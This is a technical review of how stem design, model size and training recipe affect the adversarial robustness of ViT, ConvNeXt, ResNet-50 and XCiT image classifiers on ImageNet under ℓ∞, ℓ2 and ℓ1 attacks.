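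| ConvNeXt-B | 48.5 → 50.1 (+1.5) | 23.7 → 24.8 (+1.1) |

In ConvNeXt, the convolutional stem's gain shrinks with model size because the patch-stem networks improve more. From T to B, accuracy under ℓ2 rises by about ten points with the patch stem and about two with the convolutional stem. In ConvNeXt-S, the convolutional stem adds 7.0 points under ℓ2 but nothing under ℓ∞, so the argument for using it in that model depends entirely on unseen attacks.

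With a convolutional stem, the larger ViTs lose accuracy under ℓ1 attacks. Singh and colleagues write that the convolutional-stem ViT-M beats its patch-stem counterpart on both seen and unseen attacks, but in their own results it is 1.1 points worse under ℓ1. That drop could be chance. The 1.9-point drop for ViT-B is about two standard errors even treating the two tests as independent, so it deserves more weight. Neither model shows the ten-point ℓ1 gain of ViT-S.

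The patch-stem ViT improves by 11.7 points under ℓ2 and 13.0 under ℓ1 from size S to M, but by only 3.1 and 3.9 from M to B. Size may not be the only reason, because the downloaded weights for the three ViTs came from three different clean training recipes, and the one for ViT-M used only light augmentation. If the starting weights affect robustness to unseen attacks, some of the stem's apparent gain in ViT-S may be due to starting weights that were poorly suited to such robustness.

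The one comparison for ConvNeXt-B after long training is unmatched. Chang Liu, Yinpeng Dong and colleagues trained a patch-stem version for 300 epochs, and Singh and colleagues trained a convolutional-stem version for 250 epochs, both with three attack steps. The two networks are within half a point of each other under ℓ∞, but the convolutional-stem network leads by 4.7 points under ℓ2 and 2.4 under ℓ1. The stem may therefore help ConvNeXt-B more after long training than the 50-epoch pair suggests, or the difference may come from the training recipes.

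### Other networks give mixed results

When a patch stem replaces the convolutional stem in InternImage-T, the convolutional network with movable sampling points, accuracy falls only from 48.5% to 47.2% under ℓ2 attacks and from 25.9% to 24.5% under ℓ1 attacks. Singh and colleagues take this as further support for the convolutional stem, but such small drops from single runs are weak evidence. InternImage-T with a patch stem also does about as well as ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional one. Something in InternImage-T's trunk or training seems to provide most of the robustness that ConvNeXt-T gets from its stem.

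In ResNet-50, a patch stem gives better robustness to unseen ℓ2 attacks than an overlapping stem. Croce and Hein replaced the network's overlapping stem with a patch stem and trained each version for 16 epochs with a one-step ℓ∞ attack. Accuracy under ℓ2 attacks rose from 16.7% to 35.4%, while ℓ∞ accuracy barely changed (28.1% and 27.4%). The patch stem also added 24 points to ℓ2 accuracy when the network used GELU, and 17 when it used depthwise convolutions.

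The same experiments show how unstable ℓ2 accuracy can be. Removing Layer Scale, which multiplies the output of each ConvNeXt block by a learned factor per channel, raised ℓ2 accuracy from 29.5% to 36.7% and lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by 1.4 points. Another step on the path from ResNet to ConvNeXt cut ℓ2 accuracy by 10.4 points, and the next step restored 8.1 of them. Croce and Hein used 1,000 test images, so the standard error is about 1.5 points, too small to explain these changes. A ten-point ℓ2 gain from a single pair of runs would be easy to doubt, but the gain in the small networks is more credible because it appears in three architectures and under most of the recipes.

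### ViT-B or ConvNeXt-B

For the large networks, the choice of trunk matters more than the choice of stem. Singh and colleagues trained both with a convolutional stem for 250 epochs:

| Network with convolutional stem | FLOPs (billions) | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 17.9 | 76.3% | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 16.0 | 75.9% | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |

ConvNeXt-B is 1.5 points better under ℓ∞, the attack used in training. ViT-B is 7.2 points better under ℓ2 and 8.7 points better under ℓ1, but needs about 12% more computation. If every attack used either ℓ∞ or ℓ2 at these radii, ViT-B would be more accurate overall once ℓ2 attacks made up more than about 17% of the total. ConvNeXt-B is the better choice only when the ℓ∞ limit describes the attacker well.

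Longer training widens the gap between ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B in the two norms not used in training. Between 50 and 250 epochs, ViT-B gains 1.9 points under ℓ2 and 0.9 under ℓ1, while ConvNeXt-B loses 0.9 and 1.4. Even the patch-stem ViT-B trained for only 50 epochs beats the 250-epoch ConvNeXt-B in both norms. The trade-off is mild among the small networks. After 300 epochs, the convolutional-stem ViT-S is 1.4 points behind ConvNeXt-T under ℓ∞ but about 2 points ahead under ℓ2 and ℓ1.

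Increasing model and dataset size can improve robustness to these attacks more than either choice. Wang trained a ViT with a billion parameters on more than a billion images, using only ℓ∞ attacks. It exceeded the previous best accuracy of ℓ∞-trained networks by 14.2 points under ℓ2 attacks and 12.9 points under ℓ1 attacks.

### Patches, frames and corruptions

Singh and colleagues tested only two unseen attacks, ℓ2 and ℓ1, so the stem's effect on other kinds of attack is unknown. Croce and Hein tested whole architectures trained against ℓ∞ attacks on three attacks that change only a small part of the image. The ℓ0 attack changes up to 100 pixels, the patch attack changes a 16×16 square, and the frame attack changes a border two pixels wide.

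| Network | ℓ1 | ℓ0 | Patch | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 3.9% | 6.6% | 16.3% | 24.3% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU, patch stem and depthwise convolutions | 11.2% | 14.5% | 17.1% | 20.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T, patch stem | 9.2% | 16.4% | 21.9% | 18.7% |
| ViT-S, patch stem | 21.7% | 24.5% | 21.4% | 25.8% |
| XCiT-S | 22.2% | 20.8% | 18.7% | 21.6% |

Accuracy under ℓ0 attacks roughly follows accuracy under ℓ1, as expected, since both attacks change a few values a lot. Accuracy under patch and frame attacks does not. The ResNet-50 with GELU has the lowest ℓ1 accuracy of the five models but the second-highest accuracy under the frame attack. A stem that raises ℓ1 accuracy might therefore also help against scattered pixel changes, but it may not help against patches or frames.

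Experiments on CIFAR-10 show the same pattern. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021) compares a network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks with one trained against both ℓ1 and ℓ∞. The second network did much better under the ℓ0 attack (39.5% against 7.3%), patches (37.7% against 21.6%) and adversarial JPEG distortion (38.7% against 5.1%). It did slightly worse under adversarial fog, snow, Gabor noise and elastic warping, and on ordinary image corruptions such as blur. Although these results come from a change in training rather than a stem, and from tiny images, they give no reason to expect a stem that improves ℓ1 accuracy to help against fog or snow.

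### Training on several norms instead

A designer who expects ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks can train against them directly. The obvious method runs an attack in each of the three norms on every image and trains on the most damaging one. A faster method compares the three kinds of step within a single attack. The first takes nearly three times as long as ordinary adversarial training, and the second about twice as long.

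Croce and Hein reduced the cost to about that of training on one norm. Their method, E-AT, runs either an ℓ1 or an ℓ∞ attack on each batch and chooses the norm with the higher recent error rate more often. It skips ℓ2 because a linear classifier that withstands both of the other attacks also withstands any weighted average of their perturbations. These averages include every ℓ2 perturbation up to a length of about

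$$\epsilon_2\approx\sqrt{\epsilon_1\,\epsilon_\infty}.$$

With ε∞ = 4/255 and ε1 = 255, the formula gives exactly the usual ℓ2 radius of 2. With ε1 = 75, it covers ℓ2 perturbations only up to 1.08. Their ImageNet experiments therefore use an ℓ1 radius of 255 instead of 75, so their ℓ1 figures are not comparable with those above.

One epoch of fine-tuning was enough to change the robustness of the patch-stem ViT-S by Bai and colleagues:

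| Fine-tuning of ViT-S | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 (radius 255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4% | 35.6% | 40.1% | 3.1% |
| Against ℓ2 only | 66.5% | 31.2% | 46.1% | 9.6% |
| Against ℓ1 only | 61.0% | 23.9% | 42.9% | 30.1% |
| E-AT | 62.6% | 32.2% | 46.1% | 24.8% |

After E-AT, 23.6% of images remained correctly classified whichever of the three norms the attacker chose, compared with 3.1% before. The epoch takes at most 16 passes per image, because the ℓ1 attack uses 15 steps, so it adds little to a 900-pass training run. E-AT lowers ℓ∞ accuracy by 3.4 points and clean accuracy by 3.8. Changing the stem of ViT-S raises both, as well as ℓ1 accuracy, but ℓ1 accuracy stays below 30% even at the smaller radius of 75.

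A convolutional stem and fine-tuning should be compatible. A ViT-S with a convolutional stem would start fine-tuning at 50.4% ℓ2 accuracy, higher than the patch-stem ViT-S reached after fine-tuning. Neither Singh and colleagues nor Croce and Hein report testing this combination on ImageNet.

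## Which property of the stem does the work

Replacing a patch stem with a convolutional one changes several things at once. In ConvNeXt-T, two 3×3 convolutions with stride 2 replace one 4×4 convolution with stride 4. Neighbouring windows then overlap, the kernels are smaller, and the grid shrinks in two steps instead of one. The stem also gains a normalisation layer and two GELUs. If designers knew which change mattered, they could keep it and drop the rest. Shorter trials on ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T separate some of these changes.

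### Two ResNet-50 studies that seem to disagree

Croce and Hein more than doubled ResNet-50's accuracy under ℓ2 attacks by giving it a patch stem. *Robust Principles* instead recommends a convolutional stem for the same network.

Croce and Hein's result came from a short 16-epoch schedule, starting from clean networks that had reached only 71% to 74% accuracy. They tested the patch stem alone and together with two other ConvNeXt features: GELU in place of ReLU throughout the network, and depthwise convolution with wider layers to keep the number of parameters roughly constant.

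| Change to ResNet-50 | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 28.1% | 16.7% |
| GELU | 61.8% | 29.6% | 13.6% |
| Depthwise convolutions | 63.0% | 28.5% | 19.6% |
| Patch stem | 61.4% | 27.4% | 35.4% |
| Patch stem, depthwise convolutions | 63.4% | 29.1% | 36.9% |
| Patch stem, GELU | 64.4% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| Patch stem, GELU, depthwise convolutions | 64.6% | 35.0% | 38.2% |

Every network with a patch stem scores at least 35% under ℓ2, and the rest score below 20%. Under ℓ∞, the patch stem's effect depends on the activation function. Alone, the patch stem lowers ℓ∞ accuracy by 0.7 points and GELU raises it by 1.5, but together they raise it by 5.3. The size of this interaction is uncertain because each figure comes from one run and 1,000 test images. Still, a stem's effect in a ReLU network may not carry over to one with GELU.

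The ℓ2 gain shrinks with longer training but does not disappear. Croce and Hein also trained two of these networks for 100 epochs, one with GELU only and one with all three changes. The network with all three changes was better by 7.3 points under ℓ∞ (44.0% against 36.7%) and by 15.1 points under ℓ2 (34.3% against 19.2%). After 16 epochs, the ℓ2 gap between the same two designs was 24.6 points. The 100-epoch comparison is slightly unequal because the network with all three changes had catastrophic overfitting under one-step training and needed up to three attack steps, while the other used two.

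*Robust Principles* covers only ℓ∞ attacks, but it uses all 50,000 validation images, which reduces the sampling error to about 0.2 points. It trains all networks with a fast one-step method and tests them with ten-step PGD at a radius of 4/255. "Overlap" in the table is the number of pixels that neighbouring kernel positions share along one side.

| Stem for ResNet-50 | Overlap | Clean | ℓ∞ (PGD) |
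|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 7×7, stride 2, then max-pooling | 5 | 56.05% | 30.59% |
| 7×7, stride 2, downsampling postponed | 5 | 57.08% | 33.08% |
| 4×4, stride 4 (patch stem) | 0 | 55.40% | 31.68% |
| 2×2, stride 2 (smaller patches) | 0 | 56.38% | 31.91% |
| 4×4, stride 3 | 1 | 55.75% | 32.41% |
| 4×4, stride 2 | 2 | 56.58% | 32.83% |
| 4×4, stride 1 | 3 | 56.72% | 33.20% |

The apparent conflict comes mostly from the word "convolutional". ResNet-50's original stem is convolutional, and here it does 1.1 points worse than patches. *Robust Principles* recommends a modified version with "postponed downsampling". It keeps the 7×7 convolution but removes the max-pooling layer, which passes on only the largest value in each small window. The first block of the trunk halves the grid instead. This change adds 2.5 points.

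Both studies compared the original stem with 4×4 patches. Croce and Hein measured a difference of −0.7 points under ℓ∞, and *Robust Principles* measured a difference of +1.1 points. The first figure comes from 1,000 images and has a standard error of up to 2 points, so the two results are compatible.

Max-pooling may also explain why the original stem does so badly under ℓ2 attacks. An ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the budget on a few pixels and create a few strong responses in the first layer. A weighted sum dilutes a strong response among its neighbours, but max-pooling passes it on in full, and because the pooling windows overlap, one value can set up to four outputs. This explanation is untested, since neither study reports the ℓ2 accuracy of a ResNet-50 with its 7×7 convolution but without max-pooling. That experiment would show whether the 18.7-point ℓ2 gain comes from adding patches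 or from removing max-pooling.

### Stride, overlap and width in ResNet-50

The same trials partly separate the effect of stride from that of overlap. Going from 4×4 to 2×2 patches halves the stride without creating overlap and adds 0.23 points under ℓ∞. Enlarging the kernel from 2×2 to 4×4 at the same stride creates a two-pixel overlap and adds another 0.92 points. Enlarging it further to 7×7, with postponed downsampling, adds 0.25 points.

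Repeated training runs of the original ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, so the two small steps may be noise, but the step that introduces overlap probably isn't. A 4×4 kernel also has four times as many weights as a 2×2 one, but this adds only a few thousand weights to a network of 26 million.

Each reduction in the stride of the 4×4 kernel, from 4 down to 1, raises accuracy. A smaller stride increases overlap, but it also increases computation because the next layers process a finer grid. *Robust Principles* gives no operation counts for these stems, so the last few tenths of a point may come from the extra computation rather than the overlap.

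Width matters about as much as overlap. The original stem reached 29.73% with 32 output channels, 30.59% with 64 and 32.06% with 96. *Robust Principles* attributes the drop at 32 channels to the loss of parameters, but that can't be the whole reason width matters, since going from 64 to 96 channels adds only 0.01 million parameters. More channels may let the stem keep more of the image's detail. In the ViT-S trials, narrowing the early layers also lowered accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks by about two points.

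These gains shrink when the rest of the network is better. On the plain ResNet-50, postponed downsampling alone adds 2.49 points and the wider stem alone adds 1.47. When *Robust Principles* made both changes to a ResNet-50 whose trunk already had a better distribution of depth and width, they added only 1.03 points together, from 33.87% to 34.90%. That is still more than three times the standard deviation between repeated runs. The complete set of changes raised accuracy by 9.06 points, so the stem accounts for about a ninth of the total. The last change, replacing ReLU with the smooth activation SiLU, added 3.22 points.

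Changes to the trunk can also move ℓ2 accuracy by as much as a stem does. Among Croce and Hein's steps towards ConvNeXt-T, the inverted bottleneck, which makes each block widest in the middle, lowered ℓ2 accuracy by about ten points. Using fewer activation and normalisation layers then recovered most of that loss. The finished ConvNeXt-T had an ℓ2 accuracy of 29.5%, compared with 38.2% for the much simpler modified ResNet, although its ℓ∞ accuracy was 2.9 points higher.

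### The kernel search in ConvNeXt-T

ConvNeXt-T has no max-pooling, so its results show what the convolutions do without it. Singh and colleagues tested five convolutional stems that each shrink the image fourfold. As in the ViT-S trials, the new stems started from random weights, while the patch stem in the first row was already trained. "Window" is the area of the image that affects one output of the whole stem.

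| Stem for ConvNeXt-T | Window | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4, stride 4 (patch stem) | 4×4 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 38.1% | 14.9% |
| 7×7, stride 4 | 7×7 | 69.8% | 46.6% | 38.4% | 17.6% |
| 7×7, stride 4; then 3×3, stride 1 | 15×15 | 67.5% | 43.6% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| 7×7, stride 2; then 3×3, stride 2 | 11×11 | 69.6% | 47.6% | 38.8% | 18.7% |
| 5×5, stride 2; then 3×3, stride 2 | 9×9 | 70.2% | 47.4% | 44.2% | 21.2% |
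| 3×3, stride 2; then 3×3, stride 2 | 7×7 | 69.5% | 46.2% | 47.8% | 27.7% |

Overlap alone does not produce the large gains. In both the single 7×7 convolution and the pair of 3×3 convolutions, each output depends on a 7×7 window, and neighbouring windows start four pixels apart and overlap by three pixels. Yet the pair is 9.4 points better under ℓ2 and 10.1 points better under ℓ1. The single 7×7 convolution improves on the patch stem by 0.3 points under ℓ2 and 2.7 under ℓ1. It also has a GELU that the patch stem lacks, so adding an activation after the first layer isn't enough either.

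Accuracy under ℓ2 rises clearly only when the first kernel gets smaller, from 38.8% with a 7×7 kernel to 44.2% with 5×5 and 47.8% with 3×3. Shrinking the grid in two steps with a 7×7 first kernel gains only 0.7 points under ℓ2 over the patch stem. Adding an extra layer, a 3×3 convolution after the 7×7 one without further downsampling, lowers every score.

Under ℓ∞ attacks, the order reverses. The extra computation that Singh and colleagues give as the cause is small. The whole network uses 4.66 billion FLOPs with the 7×7 first kernel and 4.59 billion with the 3×3 one.

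The trend with kernel size may not hold under the full recipe, since the clean training stage made the 5×5 and 3×3 versions nearly equal on every measure. With that stage, the 3×3 version scored 47.8% under ℓ2 and 24.6% under ℓ1. If the 5×5 version came close to those figures, the stage raised its ℓ2 and ℓ1 accuracies by more than three points each. Part of the original gap therefore reflected how well each randomly initialized stem had trained rather than how well it could perform.

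Singh and colleagues report no ℓ2 or ℓ1 results for the 7×7 version after clean training. The 7×7 version may catch up too, in which case any two-step convolutional stem would be good enough. Until someone runs that test, the 3×3 stem is the sensible choice because it needs the least computation of the three two-step designs and has the best results under unseen attacks.

### Does one ordering fit all the networks?

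In most of these results, large first kernels with max-pooling seem to do worst, patches do better, and small overlapping kernels do best. This ordering matches the ℓ2 results for ResNet-50, where patches beat the original stem, and for ConvNeXt-T, where 3×3 kernels beat patches.

The ordering does not always hold, however. In ConvNeXt-T, a large first kernel without pooling is no worse than patches. In ResNet-50, the 7×7 kernel without pooling is one of the best stems under ℓ∞, so the problem there was probably the pooling, not the kernel. The clearest counterexample comes from the ViT-S trials, where stems that began with a 7×7 kernel matched the 3×3 stem under ℓ2 and beat it under ℓ1.

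Removing max-pooling helps a ResNet-50 under ℓ∞. Overlap adds about a point in the same setting but very little in ConvNeXt-T. A small first kernel helps ConvNeXt-T under ℓ2 and ℓ1, at least when the stem starts from random weights, but ViT-S doesn't need one. None of these trials changes only the stem's normalisation or only its activation, so their separate effects are unknown.

Designers are therefore better off copying a tested stem whole. Overlap alone is a poor guide to robustness, as the single 7×7 convolution shows, and a stem that works in a ViT may not work in a ConvNeXt.

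### Patch stems and distribution shift

Patches have also gained a reputation for robustness from a different kind of test. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained convolutional networks in the ordinary way and tested them on images that differ from the training photographs, with no attacker involved. Stylized-ImageNet contains photographs repainted so that texture and shape conflict, ImageNet-C has photographs with corruptions such as noise and blur, ImageNet-R has artistic renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch has drawings.

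They started from four variants of ResNet with depthwise convolutions and replaced the original stem with patches of 4×4, 8×8 or 16×16 pixels. With larger patches, they removed some of the later downsampling so that the trunk still ended on a 7×7 grid, and added blocks to keep the computation about equal. They also tried the ViT stem of Xiao and colleagues, with four 3×3 convolutions. These are the results for the variant whose blocks are most like ConvNeXt's:

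| Stem | Clean | Stylized | Corruption error (lower is better) | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet | 79.7 | 12.9 | 47.9 | 42.9 | 30.8 |
| 4×4 patches | 80.0 | 13.5 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 30.7 |
| 8×8 patches | 79.8 | 15.7 | 46.3 | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| 16×16 patches | 77.9 | 17.0 | 43.9 | 44.6 | 32.0 |
| Four 3×3 convolutions | 79.1 | 16.6 | 48.4 | 43.2 | 30.3 |

The 16×16 patches improve every shift measure but lower clean accuracy. The 4×4 patches, the size that ConvNeXt uses, slightly raise the score on stylised images but lower it on renditions in all four variants, and they increase the corruption error in three.

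The last two rows separate the effect of patches from that of a coarse grid, because both stems shrink the image sixteenfold before the trunk. On stylised images, the two stems are within 0.8 points of each other in all four variants and both are far above the original stem, so that gain probably comes from the coarse grid. On corrupted images, the convolutional stem's error is 3.3 to 5.2 points higher than the patch stem's, so the patches themselves seem to matter there.

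These results are consistent with the adversarial ones, because a change that improves robustness to distribution shift can reduce accuracy under attack. Wang and colleagues made their networks more robust to shift by keeping only one activation layer in each block. When *Robust Principles* did the same to an adversarially trained ResNet-50, average ℓ∞ accuracy fell from about 30% to 25%. A designer who needs both kinds of robustness therefore has to test for both. For a ViT, which starts with 16×16 patches, it would be worth checking whether a convolutional stem also raises the corruption error after adversarial training.

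### What might explain the gains

Singh and colleagues describe the stem's effect on ℓ2 and ℓ1 robustness as an open question. The available explanations lead to different predictions, and the trials above test some of those predictions.

**Easier optimisation** is the best-supported explanation for the ℓ∞ gains. Convolutional stems made ordinary ViT training more stable, and adversarial training is harder than ordinary training. If this explanation is right, the gain should be largest where training is hardest and smaller when the starting weights are better. ViT-S does gain far more than ConvNeXt-T under ℓ∞, and the pre-training method of Xu and colleagues halved ViT-S's gain.

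Slower training does not explain the ℓ2 results well. In ConvNeXt-T, the two stems end up with almost the same clean and ℓ∞ accuracy, so both networks have trained well. Yet after six times more training, the patch-stem version's ℓ2 accuracy is 38%, about ten points below the convolutional-stem version's. If the patch stem only slowed training, the gap should have narrowed.

**Dimensionality reduction** is the conjecture of Croce and Hein for the patch stem's success in ResNet-50. They suggest that patches reduce the dimension of the problem because each one works on a separate subset of the input. For a vector x with d entries,

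$$\|x\|_\infty\le\|x\|_2\le\sqrt{d}\,\|x\|_\infty ,$$

so the smaller d is, the closer the two norms must be. Training against ℓ∞ attacks should then do more to protect against ℓ2 attacks.

A 4×4 patch stem does not literally reduce the dimension. It turns the 48 numbers in each patch into 96 channels in ConvNeXt-T and, at the usual width, 64 in ResNet-50. ResNet-50's original stem also outputs 64 channels on a 56×56 grid, so at that width both stems pass the same number of values to the trunk.

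A looser version of the conjecture would count the input values that feed one output of the first layer. Fewer inputs should then go with higher ℓ2 accuracy:

| Network | First kernel | Inputs per output | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4×4 (patches) | 48 | 35.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 7×7, with max-pooling | 147 | 16.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 3×3 | 27 | 47.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 4×4 (patches) | 48 | 38.1% |
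| ConvNeXt-T | 5×5 | 75 | 44.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 7×7 | 147 | 37.9% to 38.8% |
| ViT-S | 3×3 | 27 | 45.3% to 46.3% |
| ViT-S | 7×7 | 147 | 45.8% to 46.4% |
| ViT-S | 16×16 (patches) | 768 | 37.4% |

As predicted, the kernel with the most inputs does badly in each network, and the one with the fewest does well. Contrary to the prediction, however, a 5×5 kernel beats patches with fewer inputs in ConvNeXt-T, and 3×3 and 7×7 kernels do equally well in ViT-S despite a fivefold difference in inputs.

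The inequality also doesn't say which way the effect should go. Suppose one output of the first layer is a weighted sum of d inputs with weights w. An ℓ∞ attack can shift it by at most ε∞‖w‖₁ and an ℓ2 attack by at most ε₂‖w‖₂, where

$$\frac{\|w\|_1}{\sqrt d}\le\|w\|_2\le\|w\|_1 .$$

Training against ℓ∞ attacks favors a small ‖w‖₁, which also limits ‖w‖₂ for any d. A smaller d only raises the lower bound on ‖w‖₂. With fewer inputs, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 robustness are therefore more closely linked, but the output is no harder to shift with an ℓ2 attack. A deep network might behave differently, but this inequality is not enough to support the conjecture.

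**Frequency filtering** is another possible explanation. When a stem samples the image every four pixels, very fine patterns reappear in its output as false coarse patterns (aliasing) unless the stem smooths them out first. Overlapping convolutions could learn to smooth the image before each downsampling step, which would remove part of a fine-grained attack. Max-pooling doesn't smooth, which would fit its poor results in ResNet-50.

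But if this explanation were right, 7×7 kernels should beat 3×3 ones, because larger kernels can form better smoothing filters. In ConvNeXt-T they do much worse under ℓ2. A smoothing stem should also help with noisy images, but Wang and colleagues found a higher corruption error with the convolutional stem than with 16×16 patches. This is weaker evidence because their networks were not adversarially trained. Neither Singh and colleagues nor Croce and Hein measured which frequencies their stems let through, though this would be fairly easy to do with the robust models that Singh and colleagues released.

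**Alignment with the patch grid** gives an attacker no special advantage against an adversarially trained ViT-S, at least when the attack is an adversarial patch. A weakness there would be a more direct reason to avoid patches, since an attacker might exploit the borders between them. Croce and Hein tested 16×16 squares that the attacker can fill freely, placing each one either exactly on one cell of ViT-S's grid or across the corner where four cells meet. In an ordinary ViT-S, the aligned squares raised the loss far more. After adversarial training, that pattern disappeared, and 24.7% of images withstood the aligned squares compared with 22.5% for the others.

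None of these explanations accounts for why the two ConvNeXt-T stems tied at 42.4% under ℓ2 with one training recipe. The design fixes kernel size, overlap and the number of inputs, so any direct benefit from them should appear whatever the augmentation. The tie suggests that the stem, the augmentation and the starting weights all influence which of many possible solutions the training finds.

The kernel search supports this view. A 7×7 kernel whose outer weights are all zero computes the same function as a 3×3 kernel, so the ConvNeXt-T with a 7×7 first kernel could have matched the ℓ2 accuracy of the 3×3 version, but training did not find such a solution. One could test the idea by placing the trained 3×3 kernels in the centre of 7×7 ones, filling the rest with zeros and continuing the adversarial training. If ℓ2 accuracy stayed near 48%, the large kernel would not be harmful in itself,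 and effort would be better spent on how to initialise the stem than on its shape. If accuracy fell back towards 39%, ℓ∞ training would be moving large kernels towards solutions that are weak under ℓ2, and keeping the first kernel small would be worthwhile whatever the starting weights.

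## Hybrid networks adversarially trained on ImageNet

Hybrids have both convolution and self-attention in the trunk, but arrange them differently. CoAtNet uses convolutional stages first, while the feature map is large, and attention stages later, when it is small. This order reduces computation, which for self-attention grows with the square of the number of positions. Each MaxViT block applies a convolution, then attention within small windows, then attention among positions spaced evenly across the whole image. XCiT keeps the isotropic trunk of ViT and adds small convolutions to each block.

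Most of the adversarial evidence on ImageNet concerns XCiT, which Debenedetti and colleagues trained in three sizes. Neither they nor Singh and colleagues trained a CoAtNet or a MaxViT, so neither study has a matched comparison for those designs. Singh and colleagues also left out XCiT and Swin because of their limited computing budget. XCiT's results are a poor guide to CoAtNet and MaxViT because XCiT uses an unusual form of attention.

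### Inside an XCiT block

El-Nouby, Touvron and colleagues (2021) designed *XCiT* to reduce the computation that attention needs on large images. Their smallest standard-width model, XCiT-S12, has 12 blocks and turns a 224×224 image into 14×14 = 196 tokens with 384 channels each, like ViT-S. Each block has three parts, each of which normalises its input with LayerNorm and adds its output to that input.

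The first part is cross-covariance attention. As in a ViT, the block multiplies the tokens by three learned matrices to get queries Q, keys K and values V, each with one row per token and one column per channel. Ordinary attention compares rows, so it measures how similar two positions are. Cross-covariance attention compares columns:

$$\text{XCA}(Q,K,V)=V\,\operatorname{softmax}\!\big(\hat K^{\top}\hat Q/\tau\big).$$

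The hats mean that each column is scaled to length 1, and τ is a learned number that controls how sharply the softmax concentrates weight on the largest entries. Each entry of K̂ᵀQ̂ measures how similar a key channel and a query channel are across all 196 positions. The softmax turns these entries into weights, and every token then mixes its own channels with the same weights.

Cross-covariance attention in XCiT-S12 splits the channels into eight heads of 48, so each attention map is 48×48 instead of 196×196. The main matrix products then take about a quarter of the operations they need in ordinary attention. The saving grows with the number of tokens. A 384×384 image with 8×8 patches has 2,304 tokens, and these products then take 1/48 as many operations.

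The drawback is that tokens don't receive each other's values directly and influence each other only through the shared weights, which depend on the whole image. The second part of the block, local patch interaction, therefore applies two 3×3 depthwise convolutions with batch normalisation and a GELU between them. Each convolution passes information one grid position further in every direction, so information from a token can reach the opposite corner of the 14×14 grid after seven blocks. Together, the two convolutions have only 6,912 weights.

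The third part is an ordinary feed-forward layer. It expands each token from 384 to 1,536 numbers, applies a GELU and reduces it to 384 again. It processes each token separately but mixes all the channels, which neither of the other parts does. It has about 1.18 million weights, by far the most of the three. After the last block, two more layers gather the tokens into a single class token for the classifier.

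XCiT is an unusual hybrid because it moves content between positions almost entirely by convolution, whereas ViT uses attention. It may resemble isotropic ConvNeXt, which also has a 14×14 grid and depthwise convolutions, as closely as it resembles ViT.

In ordinary training, both parts matter. El-Nouby and colleagues removed one component of XCiT-S12 at a time and measured clean accuracy:

| XCiT-S12 | Clean accuracy |
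|---|---|
| Complete | 82.0% |
| Patch stem instead of the usual stem | 81.1% |
| Without local patch interaction | 80.8% |
| Without cross-covariance attention | 75.9% |

The second row matters most for judging XCiT's robustness, because it shows that the usual stem isn't a patch stem.

### Results under the light recipe

Debenedetti and colleagues trained each network below for 110 epochs at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, with light augmentation. Singh and colleagues later tested some of these models against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, but not the ViT-S.

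| Network | Stem | Parameters | FLOPs (billions) | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Patch | 22M | 4.6 | 66.8% | 37.9% | not reported | not reported |
| XCiT-S12 | Convolutional | 26M | 4.8 | 72.3% | 41.8% | 46.2% | 22.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Patch | 29M | 4.5 | 71.6% | 44.4% | 45.3% | 21.8% |
| XCiT-M12 | Convolutional | 46M | 8.5 | 74.0% | 45.2% | 48.2% | 22.7% |
| XCiT-L12 | Convolutional | 104M | 19.0 | 73.8% | 47.6% | 49.4% | 23.7% |

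Under the ℓ∞ attack used in training, the hybrid XCiT-S12 scores 3.9 points higher than ViT-S and 2.7 points lower than ConvNeXt-T. Both gaps are larger than sampling error. ConvNeXt-T has a patch stem and no attention, so good ℓ∞ robustness doesn't require combining convolution and attention. Under ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, XCiT-S12 leads ConvNeXt-T by about a point, which could be due to chance.

The ℓ∞ results don't seem to depend on a weakness in the attack. If XCiT's gradients were misleading, an attack that uses no gradients should find errors that the gradient attacks missed. Debenedetti and colleagues report that among the images that survived both APGD attacks, FAB broke only one and Square Attack broke none. (They count 2,345 survivors out of 5,000, which would be 46.9% and not 41.8%, so the count may belong to another model.)

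XCiT's advantage under unseen attacks can look much larger when the training recipes differ. In 2022, Croce and Hein compared Debenedetti's XCiT-S with a ConvNeXt-T they had trained themselves. XCiT-S led by 14.7 points under ℓ2 (45.3% against 30.6%) and by 13.0 under ℓ1, and they concluded that the transformer-based models generalise best to unseen attacks. When both networks are trained with the light recipe, the ℓ2 gap is 0.9 points. Nearly all of XCiT-S's ℓ2 lead in the 2022 comparison therefore came from how ConvNeXt-T was trained, not from its lack of attention.

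### The recipe can reverse the ranking

Debenedetti and colleagues tuned their training settings on XCiT-N12, a very small XCiT, so the light recipe might suit XCiT better than the other networks. They also trained each network with the usual ViT recipe, which has heavy augmentation and a weight decay of 0.05, and repeated the comparison with ℓ2 attacks in training. Each entry gives robust accuracy with the usual recipe and then with the light one. The ℓ2 column uses a radius of 3 instead of 2, so its figures can't be compared with other ℓ2 results.

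| Network | Trained and tested on ℓ∞ | Trained and tested on ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 32.7% → 37.9% | 31.1% → 36.2% |
| XCiT-S12 | 28.7% → 41.8% | 29.4% → 39.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | collapsed → 44.4% | collapsed → 41.4% |
| PoolFormer-M12 | 34.1% → 34.7% | 32.1% → 36.0% |

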